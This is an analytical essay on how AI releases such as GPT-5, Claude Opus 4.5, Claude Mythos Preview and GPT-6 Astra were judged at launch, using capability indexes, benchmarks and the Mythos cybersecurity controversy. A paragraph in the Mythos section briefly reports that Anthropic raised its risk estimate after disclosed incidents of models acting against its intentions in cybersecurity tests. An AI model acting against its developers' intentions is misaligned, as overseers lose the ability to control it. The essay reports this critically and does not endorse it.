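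METR's time horizons are better suited to the question because they use one scale throughout. On that scale, GPT-5's step was a little smaller than GPT-4's (4.6 doublings against 5.2), but it took five months less. The horizon doubled about every 6.2 months during GPT-5's step, compared with every 6.6 months during GPT-4's. Critics who say GPT-5's step was smaller and defenders who say progress was slightly faster are therefore both right.

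### One model, three baselines

The ECI, which is scaled so that GPT-5 scores 150, allows a more detailed calculation for the models since GPT-4. The last column below gives the gain expected between the two releases from Epoch AI's trends. These are 6 points a year before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024 and 14 points a year afterwards.

| Baseline | Released | ECI | GPT-5's gain | Gain predicted by the trend |
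|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 23.8 | 21.6 |

(Epoch re-estimates the scores as it adds data, so they differ slightly between editions.)

GPT-5 hardly improved on OpenAI's o3-pro. The 90 percent interval for o3-pro, 146.0 to 151.3, includes GPT-5's score, so the index can't establish that GPT-5 was better. With GPT-4 as the baseline, the gain is almost ten times as large. But both gains are close to what the trend predicts for the time elapsed, which was two months since o3-pro and 29 months since GPT-4.

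Epoch calculated the rate of 14 points a year partly from models that came out after GPT-5, which nobody could have included in the calculation in August 2025. This makes no difference here, because a line from o1-mini in September 2024 to o3-pro in June 2025 rises at 14.6 points a year.

GPT-4.5 is a misleading baseline for GPT-5. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 by twice as much as the trend predicts, but GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model and scored five points below o1, which OpenAI had released two months before GPT-4.5. Comparing a new model with an older one that was already behind can make the new model seem ahead of schedule. A test for a trend break must therefore use the best model available before the release as its baseline.

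Obsolete mainly complained that people compared GPT-5 with models a few months old and GPT-4 with much older technology. That is a fair criticism of anyone who concluded that progress had stopped. But GPT-4 also improved on its recent predecessors by much more than GPT-5 did. It scored about 13 points higher than the earliest version of GPT-3.5 in Epoch's table (113.0, from June 2023), roughly five times GPT-5's lead over o3-pro. People who found GPT-4 more astonishing were describing a real difference in what they experienced at release.

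Their experience also depended on which model they had been using. Someone switching to GPT-5 from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o gained about 21 points, while someone switching from o3-pro gained two or three.

### Why each new model looks small

Suppose capability rises steadily by 14 points a year. If one company releases a model every two years, each model will score 28 points higher than the last, and everyone will notice. If another company releases one every two months, each will score about 2.3 points higher than the last, which is within the usual measurement error. The second company's customers get the improvements sooner, but no single release looks like a leap to them.

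AI moved from something like the first pattern to the second. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, and by Epoch AI's count no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At 14 ECI points a year, seven weeks of progress is about 1.9 points.

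Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concluded that frequent releases explain the disappointment with GPT-5 better than a slowdown does. Another Epoch AI analysis supports this, finding that the best ECI score had been rising about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before. That calculation includes models released after GPT-5, so it could not have settled the argument in August 2025. The Decoder offers a second, compatible explanation, which is that GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals needed a year to match.

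By late 2026 the frontier had moved about as far beyond GPT-5 as GPT-5 had moved beyond GPT-4, in little more than half the time. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 Pro*, a page comparing that model with others, lists a best score of 173 and ranks GPT-5 71st of 242 models. The frontier had risen 23 points since GPT-5, through many releases that each added a few points.

### Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Its ECI score is 149.97, slightly below that of GPT-5, which was more than three months old, and three points below that of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released six days earlier. Opus 4.5 so never set a record, and Epoch AI lists it among the "other" releases. But it gained 3.0 points over Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 in eight weeks, compared with the 2.1 expected from the trend.

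METR's measurements do not show a sudden leap either. In January 2026, METR put Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes and GPT-5's at 214. That is an increase of about 50 percent in the three and a half months between the two releases, or a doubling about every six months, which is no faster than the trend METR had already found. METR had reported 137 minutes for GPT-5 at launch, but the figure rose when it changed its set of tasks. It later cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent.

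Yet a year later Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about language models, called Opus 4.5 "a consequential model". Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, explains that it made coding agents reliable enough for him to use every day. A coding agent is a program that lets a model edit files and run commands until it has finished a programming task. With earlier models, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, had needed too many corrections to save him time, but with Opus 4.5 its first attempt was usually right.

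Willison had not noticed this on the day of the release. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) describes his weekend with a preview version, which did most of the work on a large revision of one of his programs, changing 39 files in two days. The preview expired on Sunday evening before he had finished, so he switched back to Sonnet 4.5 and "kept on working at the same pace". He thought the new model was excellent but could not say with confidence that his tasks had revealed a meaningful difference between the two.

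Other early reactions varied. *Anthropic releases Opus 4.5*, a post by a blogger without preview access, concluded from the benchmarks that there was "no more step change now". TheZvi's *Claude Opus 4.5* was enthusiastic, and told readers to ask whether they got to use Opus rather than whether they needed to. Anthropic's announcement quoted testers who said that tasks nearly impossible for Sonnet 4.5 were now within reach. Willison wrote in 2026 that their claim had held up. The testers' judgement was correct at the time, although Anthropic could choose which testers to quote.

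### Why a weekend was not enough

Willison's experience that weekend is compatible with a large difference between the models. Suppose the older model gets 80 percent of tasks right and the newer one 90 percent. The user then has to step in half as often, which over months could decide whether the agent is worth using. But if each model attempts only 20 tasks, the older one will fail about four times on average and the newer one about twice. In roughly one such comparison in four, the newer model will do no better, just by chance. After 500 tasks each, the older model would have failed about 100 times and the newer one about 50, and the difference would be clear.

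He similarly concluded that ordinary programming work was a less effective test than he had expected. He regretted not keeping a collection of tasks that existing models failed, to try on the new one. He also wanted developers to publish prompts on which the previous model failed and the new one succeeded. Outsiders could check these on the first day, but they would need to run each prompt many times, because a company could pick a few lucky successes.

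Hindsight may explain some of his later account, but probably not all of it. On 4 January 2026, six weeks after the release, Willison (2026) was already calling Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 an inflection point. He thought models had improved gradually until they crossed "an invisible capability line" and could suddenly solve much harder coding problems. If so, the ECI could rise smoothly even as his work changed suddenly. A 50 percent time horizon might also fail to show such a threshold, because most people wouldn't rely on an agent that fails half the time.

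The details of the story have changed, however. In January he paired Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December, but by November 2026 he was pairing it with the GPT-5.1 models.

### One programmer's turning point?

Others changed their minds too, as Willison had. The posts he collected under the tag *november-2025-inflection* (2026) include one quoting Andrej Karpathy, who said in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of such agents, found Opus 4.5 and its successors an order of magnitude better than models released months earlier. He complained that he could not say so publicly without sounding like a promoter.

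All of them are programmers describing their own work, and posts under that tag will naturally come more from people who noticed a turning point than from people who didn't. Self-reports about productivity can also be wrong. Obsolete mentions an earlier METR experiment suggesting that AI tools can slow programmers down while making them think they are working faster. Willison also recalls that he and many others spent the December holidays experimenting with the new agents, so some of them may have noticed a change that winter because they finally had time to discover what agents could already do in October.

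A record of what people did would be better evidence, and Willison points to one for Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify. His public programming contributions were sparse from June to November 2025, then rose sharply from December to February. In March he used an agent to run about 120 experiments on Liquid, which is twenty-year-old software, and made it 53 percent faster on its benchmarks. That is a different way of working, but one executive's record can't show how common it was.

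Andrew O'Shei, who works on the design of AI systems, proposed a stricter test two days after Willison's essay. In *Real AI inflection points alter system architecture* (O'Shei, 2026), he argues that a model marks a turning point only if it forces a change in how people design software or what it costs to run. For example, a team might be able to remove the checks it had built around an unreliable model. He suggests looking back over a year and asking "which failures quietly stopped happening".

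Other people can check the result of this test, since a team's designs and error logs don't depend on one user's impressions. But O'Shei does not apply it to Opus 4.5 and gives no data. Willison's evidence satisfies a looser version, because he and several others clearly changed how they write software, but his evidence gives little indication of whether they also changed the design of what they built. O'Shei says that tools, evaluation methods and oversight have to mature before a team can trust a new capability in production, so nobody could apply the test in a model's first week.

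He also worries that people who see a structural shift in every improvement will keep rewriting their systems. Willison counted three inflection points in twelve months. The second was Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. He found that it could solve almost any problem by persisting if he gave it a clear goal and the right tools. It set an ECI record, but by only 0.8 points over a model less than seven weeks old. The third was a rapid improvement in three-dimensional modelling and game design that autumn, which would matter far more to a game developer than to most people who use language models.

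Willison could not decide whether Claude Fable 5.2 was a fourth inflection point or "just another incremental improvement", even though he had published eight releases of his software with its help in three weeks. Those releases included solutions to problems he had been putting off for years.

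## Claude Mythos Preview (2026): compared with GPT-2

Unlike Opus 4.5, which earned its reputation over weeks of daily use, Claude Mythos Preview had one from the day Anthropic announced it, 7 April 2026, although hardly anyone outside the company could try it. Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them.

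Anthropic instead gave eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software would also get access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days. It hoped to make models of this class widely available eventually, but first wanted to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model.

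Anthropic claimed that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that the software's maintainers had already fixed. These included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the flawed line of FFmpeg code five million times without detecting the problem.

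For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a longer text. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the full text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written the same text in April.

### The earlier alarm

Critics quickly brought up GPT-2. RubicOnline asked, "You know who else once said that their model was too dangerous?" and answered that it was OpenAI, seven years earlier. The blogger Joseph Crawford took the security problem seriously, but felt that safety concerns and the pursuit of attention were becoming hard to tell apart, as they had in 2019. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that companies write the documents accompanying new models mainly to attract customers and investors, so readers should treat them with significant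 scepticism.

Some of the same people were behind both decisions. According to Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?*, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was OpenAI's research director in 2019 and insisted that the world needed time to prepare for GPT-2. Jack Clark, who managed OpenAI's communications about the release, also helped found Anthropic. It is fair to ask how good their judgement of GPT-2 was.

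Others thought the two cases were too different for that to matter much. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, described the GPT-2 decision as "caution born out of ignorance", whereas Anthropic's messaging suggested that it knew exactly what Mythos could do. In *Claude Mythos #2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that GPT-2 had turned out to be harmless, but thought the worry had been reasonable when nobody knew what such a model could do. He objected to the idea that people should get to warn of a danger only once, and wrote that a warning can be "wise but incorrect".

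| | GPT-2 (2019) | Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Convincing samples of text and a list of possible misuses | Flaws in widely used software, a few of them already repaired |
| Early outside checks | Very few; some journalists had seen the full model | Tests by a British government institute, and reports from partners and maintainers |
| Replication | Students published a similar model after six months | Within about two months, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close to an early version on security tests |
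| Revenue given up | Little, because the model had no established commercial use | Sales to the public |
| Wider release | The full model, after nine months | A successor with safeguards, after two months |

Romero took the lost revenue as a sign that Anthropic must have had a good reason. That is some evidence of sincerity, but Anthropic may have given up less than it appears to have. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's Opus models, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had less computing power to spare than OpenAI, so it might not have been able to serve many customers anyway. One security researcher he quotes also thought the publicity would help Anthropic sell shares later in the year.

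Inventing the flaws would have been very risky for Anthropic, because Google and Microsoft could have contradicted it about their own software. Instead, both companies joined the project. But security companies had their own reasons to sound worried. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity".

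### What outsiders could check

Nobody outside Anthropic could examine most of the evidence in April, because maintainers had repaired less than 1 percent of the flaws. Contractors for Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them. This is a useful check on whether the model exaggerated, but it was not independent, because the contractors worked for Anthropic.

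In a more independent test, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos succeeded in 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any tasks at that level before April 2025. But the simulated targets had almost no defences, and Martin compared the result to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Later that spring, AISI tested the version that Anthropic's partners had received. It completed one difficult simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would fail ten times in a row only about 3 percent of the time. Mythos was therefore probably better than the others, but ten attempts are too few to tell by how much.

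The security company Aisle claimed that small, cheap models could do much of the same work as Mythos Preview. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, wrote that Aisle had replicated Anthropic's findings with older public models. He called the announcement "very much a PR play" but considered the underlying problem real and urgent.

However, Aisle had made the task much easier by giving the models the relevant piece of code and asking what was wrong with it. All eight models it tested recognised one of the flaws Anthropic had described, but many also reported flaws in sound code, which would make them hard to use for a real search. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections of code and only one contains a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw but misjudges 20 percent of the sound sections would produce about 2,000 false reports, and a person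 would have to check them all. Mowshowitz proposed a fairer test, in which a sceptic would use an older model to find new flaws as serious as those Mythos had found, with a similar budget and time.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. Mythos was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws. In one of Anthropic's tests, according to The Decoder, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos succeeded 181 times.

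The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. In April, the number of newly recorded serious flaws at 21 organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262 percent above. But these organisations had started searching much harder, with up to $100 million of free use, so an older model might have found many of the same flaws.

The programming tool curl was a harder test, because people and other AI tools had already searched its code many times. Mythos reported five flaws, but only one was real, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Its advantage may mainly be that it makes fewer false reports and better judges which flaws matter.

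### What one false alarm says about the next

GPT-2 should affect how much people trust a later warning, but an example with made-up numbers shows that the effect can be small. Suppose every company is either careful or publicity-seeking, and that warnings that a model would cause serious harm if anyone could use it are right 60 percent of the time when they come from careful companies and 10 percent of the time when they come from publicity-seeking ones. If an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be either kind, the chance that its first warning is right is 35 percent.

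The first warning then proves wrong. A careful company's warning is wrong 40 percent of the time and a publicity-seeking company's 90 percent, so the probability that the company is careful falls from 50 percent to

(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 31 percent.

The chance that its next warning is right is now

0.31 × 0.6 + 0.69 × 0.1 = 25 percent.

The false alarm has therefore reduced the observer's trust in the next warning from 35 to 25 percent, which is a considerable drop but far from proof that the next warning is wrong.

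This time, independent programmers confirm that the new model found serious flaws in their software. Suppose this confirmation is eight times as likely if the warning is right as if it is wrong. The odds that the warning is right then rise from about 1:3 to about 8:3, a probability of about 73 percent. This evidence matters much more than the company's one earlier false alarm, since the probability would have been 81 percent without that false alarm.

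A sceptic can reasonably dispute the factor of eight. If older models could have found many of the same flaws, programmers would have confirmed some of them even if the new model was no great danger. If the evidence is only twice as likely when the warning is right as when it is wrong, the probability rises to 40 percent. The argument about Aisle and curl is in effect about the size of this factor, which critics who cite only GPT-2 do not consider.

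The example is also unfair to OpenAI, which had not predicted that GPT-2 would cause serious harm. If a careful company warns of a 5 percent chance of harm, its model should still prove harmless 95 percent of the time. A publicity-seeking company might give the same warning about models that always prove harmless. If an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be either kind, one harmless release should lower the probability that it is careful only from 50 to 49 percent. The observer would need to see how dozens of such warnings turned out to judge whether the company's estimates were accurate.

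Critics can cite few earlier cases because most delayed releases are less memorable than GPT-2's. When Mowshowitz called GPT-2 the only earlier model that a company had withheld in this way, readers pointed out that OpenAI had also held back GPT-4 for months and had given o3 to safety testers for several months before releasing it. He replied that OpenAI had known how to release those models and just needed time to do it properly. That distinction is reasonable, but it leaves GPT-2 as the only earlier case for comparison.

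### Whose trend did Mythos break?

People also argued about whether Mythos was ahead of the trend, which is a separate question from whether it was dangerous. In the technical document, Anthropic introduced its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's private ones. To check whether progress had sped up, the company drew one straight line through the scores of its best models up to a chosen date and another through the scores after it. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on the date.

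The range is wide because Anthropic had so few models to fit. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the underlying rates. If the second line starts at Opus 4.5, the rate of progress rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it starts at Opus 4.6, the rate rises from 15.7 to 67.4, but that line covers only two months. The author estimated from Anthropic's graph that the score rose about 8 points in those months, or 48 points a year. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the rate would have been 24.

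To guard against seeing a trend break in every new model, Anthropic recalculated the index for the date of each earlier release, using only the data available then, and checked whether that model would also have looked like a break. It concluded that Mythos appeared to be above the trend, but that the error bars were quite large, partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely. Anthropic did not know whether the faster progress would continue.

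The writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale and compared Mythos with models from every company. On his graph, Mythos was above Anthropic's trend but not the industry's. Earlier Claude models had scored well below OpenAI's, and Mythos moved Anthropic narrowly into the lead. Gary Marcus cited the graph in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* as evidence that Mythos was "not actually far off trend", although he thought it was very good at coding compared with its predecessors. Because Marcus relied on Naam's graph, his agreement is not independent evidence for Naam's finding.

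The conversion is uncertain. thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disputed whether Naam's comparison was meaningful. Anthropic warned that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, because the two datasets share few models and tests. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the converted score at about 161 but says this is probably slightly too high, because Anthropic set its scale using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

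Even so, the score of 161 is accurate enough to show how the choice of baseline changes the answer. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 147.5 in June 2025. At the industry's rate of 14 points a year, the best model should have scored about 159 ten months later, so Mythos was at most about 2 points ahead. Anthropic later published a trend line for its own models up to Opus 4.6, which rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos was 5.8 points above that line.

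| Baseline | Points ahead | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier models | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| The best models from all companies | About 2, probably less | Less than 2 |

Todd first suggested that the two indexes disagreed because they contained different tests. A commenter pointed out that Naam had used Anthropic's own scores, so both graphs showed the same measurement of Mythos. A company that has been trailing its rivals can jump well ahead of its own trend just by catching up with them.

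Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's trend was the better guide. Claude models had weaknesses on the public index that Mythos presumably shared, so reaching the top despite them should raise expectations for Anthropic's next models. That is a good argument for anyone forecasting what Anthropic will do, but it gives little reason to think that the world's most capable model had arrived early.

He also argued that the real break from the trend was Anthropic finding a way to make larger models worth training again, after companies had stopped increasing their size. Mythos itself, he thought, fit the trend after allowing for its larger size and the time that had passed. Todd likewise considered an unusually large training run a likely explanation, along with catching up, and noted that the price suggested a model about five times larger. A company can't repeat such an increase every two months.

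Anthropic considered whether AI was already speeding up its own research, and concluded that people had made the advances behind Mythos, though it could not publish the details. In the first weeks of internal use, employees claimed several times that Mythos had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on these claims and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind. In some cases, a person had specified the approach and the model had reliably carried it out.

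Later models suggest that Mythos was not the start of much faster progress. Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and was only 1.0 point above the earlier trend line, or less than a month ahead of it. Opus 4.7 came too soon for Mythos to have helped much in building it, so it is better evidence about the effect of model size than about whether AI is speeding up research. Epoch AI still finds a straight-line trend for the industry as a whole in data that include models from July 2026.

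A general index can obscure a jump in one skill. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them about exploiting flaws, Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the industry's trend, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. Mythos probably broke the trend in the skill Anthropic had warned about, even if it was close to the industry's trend overall.

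### After April

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, had urged Anthropic to release Mythos with safeguards that refused too many security requests, because a developer learns more about a model when the public uses it. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that defenders needed a head start. In April, he found that forecasters on the prediction site Manifold expected general access around the start of September.

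The wider release came sooner and in a different form. In June, Anthropic released a new model in two configurations: Fable 5, which had safeguards and was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which was for approved users. Anthropic could now sell the model while restricting its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI had no established way to do this with GPT-2 in 2019.

Greenblatt had estimated that letting anyone download Mythos in February would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that selling access in early March with hastily built safeguards would have caused tens of billions. He stressed that he was not a security expert and had low confidence in these figures. The estimates can't be checked against outcomes, because Anthropic did neither. Fable 5 isn't a fair test of the second estimate, since defenders had been repairing software for two months by the time it came out.

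OpenAI made GPT-5.5 widely available, so it comes closer to providing the comparison that was missing for GPT-2. Epoch AI noted in June that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. This is evidence against the most extreme fears, but it covers only the first weeks after launch and a model that was worse than Mythos at exploiting flaws. Mowshowitz predicted in April that if Project Glasswing worked and the internet survived, people would cite this as proof that there had been no danger.

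Limiting who can use a model does little to reduce the risk that the model itself misbehaves. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against its intentions from "very low" to "low", because recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Mowshowitz had warned in April that the biggest dangers would come from companies' internal use of their models.

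There is less evidence about how many flaws people have repaired. Epoch AI's figures for April and May count only newly recorded flaws, and Anthropic's project page, updated on 6 October 2026, still gives no total for repairs. The number of repairs would be a good test of whether the partners used their head start, because it doesn't depend on whether criminals tried to attack in the meantime.

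## GPT-6 Astra (2026): announced as a historic model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would one day see it as a milestone. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that he told journalists he imagined people in a couple of years asking "when was it really that AGI was created?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI system as intelligent as a human being. Brockman's own answer was "I think it's going to be about this time", and he added, "I think it might be about this model."

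Brockman went further elsewhere in the briefing, saying he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there", though he left readers to decide for themselves. But when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The term had once mattered in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but Brockman said it no longer did.

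Business Standard points out that OpenAI's written launch materials made no formal claim of AGI. The company's president went further than those materials, whereas with GPT-2 in 2019 it was the headlines that went further than OpenAI's announcement.

### Huang, ARC Prize and Marcus

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media within days that "AGI has arrived". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, so Huang had a commercial interest in the claim. He had also said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, so we can learn little from his September post about what had changed since then.

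Brockman had pointed to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation calls the results a major milestone and a "step-function change", but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The test's puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The foundation had also said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not make its standard for AGI stricter after seeing the result.

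Gary Marcus, who had sharply criticised GPT-3, responded more favourably to Astra. In the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes him as saying that Astra looked "pretty impressive" and that several reports suggested a genuine advance, though he wanted to see more. Marcus also felt vindicated, because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra had made such models while playing ARC Prize's games. It recorded the position of objects and the order of its planned moves in a compact, code-like shorthand. This supports Marcus's view that symbols are useful, but a defender of neural networks could reply that Astra had come up with the shorthand by itself.

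Two Australian academics doubted that a test could settle whether Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that there would probably never be a single test for AGI, and said he was confident that Astra would fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that the definitions were too loose. Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI would work largely on its own and do better than people at most jobs that have economic value, but the company has also described AGI as AI that is generally smarter than humans. Johnson asked which humans this meant and what the AI had to be smarter at.

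ARC Prize has a third definition, the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. A model could learn new games as quickly as people and still do accounting badly, so the choice of definition matters. Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step office work. That score is hard to reconcile with the charter's definition, although OpenAI gave no human score for comparison.

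Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that declaring it would have no significance.

### A forecast about a later judgement

Brockman's remark about looking back is a prediction of what people will say in about 2028. It will come true only if people agree by then that AGI exists, date its arrival to around September 2026, and credit Astra rather than another model of the time. Suppose an optimist gives the first a 70 percent chance, the second 50 percent if the first happens, and the third 50 percent if both do. The chance of all three is then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 18 percent.

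Astra's release-day scores are evidence of what it could do, but poor evidence of which model people will later choose as a milestone, because, as Danto argued, that depends on events that have not happened yet. People may also come to value something OpenAI did not emphasise at the launch. Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher, mentioned that earlier models had played a major part in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. Siegler thought this was arguably far more important than the talk of AGI. If AI systems eventually take over AI research, historians may remember Astra for this, or they may remember the first model to do the work without people.

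The prediction could also come true merely because it was publicized. Siegler expected every headline to repeat Brockman's words, and a later writer who needs a date for AGI may choose the day OpenAI's president proposed one.

Brockman's forecast can't be scored because "might" and "about this time" fit too many outcomes. A better forecast would specify who will judge it and when, such as a probability that most AI researchers surveyed in September 2028 will name Astra as the first AGI.

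### 62.7 percent or 99.9 percent

ARC-AGI-3 gives a model simple games it has never seen, without instructions. The model has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, and it scores higher if it uses fewer moves. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of them.

A program called a harness passes each state of the game to the model and returns its move. ARC Prize tested Astra with two of them. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the conversation when it becomes long. These are some of the scores on games that ARC Prize does not publish:

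| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory mattered more than effort. Astra did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and the maximum.

Only the 62.7 percent can fairly be compared with earlier models' scores, because it comes from the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to test every company's models in the same way. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed those two scores beside Astra's 99.9 percent and explained the different setup in a footnote. Many outlets then repeated the comparison of 99.9 with 7.8. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*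 that its launch coverage did so. The caveat was available on launch day, when Buntz (2026) gave both of Astra's scores in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

OpenAI had reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that Sol's scores tripled when it kept its reasoning and condensed its conversations. If the same factor applied to Sol's 7.8 percent, Sol would have scored about 23 percent with an adapter, still far below Astra's 99.9 percent.

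The adapter arguably makes the comparison with people fairer, since people remember what they were thinking a move earlier. On 96 percent of levels, Astra with the adapter needed fewer moves than the typical person who finished the level. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to solve the games.

When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 percent. The rise to 62.7 percent in less than six months shows that models became much better at working out unfamiliar games, but not that they became 125 times as intelligent. ARC Prize designs its tests around things that current models do badly, so the first scores are bound to be low. ARC Prize also found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as a person once they understand how a game works. A model's score on a game may therefore stay low until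 it fully understands the game, then rise sharply.

By a rough estimate from the ECI formula, if ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, 0.21, going from 0.5 to 62.7 percent would take about 28 ECI points, or two years of progress at the recent rate. But Astra was only 17 points above GPT-5, which had come out more than a year earlier. Either scores on ARC-AGI-3 rise much more steeply with capability than scores on the original test, or models improved far more at these games than in general, and one test is not enough to tell which.

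### 133 days of progress

Epoch AI scored OpenAI's model of April 2026 at 162 and Astra, which came out 133 days later, at 167. At the trend of 14 points a year, the expected gain was

14 × 133 ÷ 365 = 5.1 points.

Astra gained 5 points in 4.4 months. At the trend rate, a gain of that size takes 4.3 months, so by this measure Astra did not break the trend. The scores are rounded, so the real gain could be anywhere from 4 to 6 points, but even 6 points would put Astra less than a month ahead of the trend.

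Epoch AI later revised Astra's score to 166. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares this with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released two days before Astra. The 2-point lead equals less than two months of progress and is within the usual measurement error. Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index. On the software engineering index, it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167, although OpenAI had called Astra the best model for that work.

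The launch table gives a similarly mixed picture. All the scores below are percentages that OpenAI published.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific work with command-line tools (Terminal-Bench Science) | 64.6 | 22.4 | 52.6 |
| Automating office work (AutomationBench) | 41.4 | 18.1 | 31.4 |
| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 97.6 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
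| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 74.1 | 72.7 | 67.4 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96.0 | 94.6 | 93.7 |
| Difficult expert questions, with tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 57.2 | Not given | 65.0 |

People can cite the first row, where Astra scored almost three times as high as Sol, as evidence of a leap, or the fifth, where no model had much room to improve, as evidence of stagnation.

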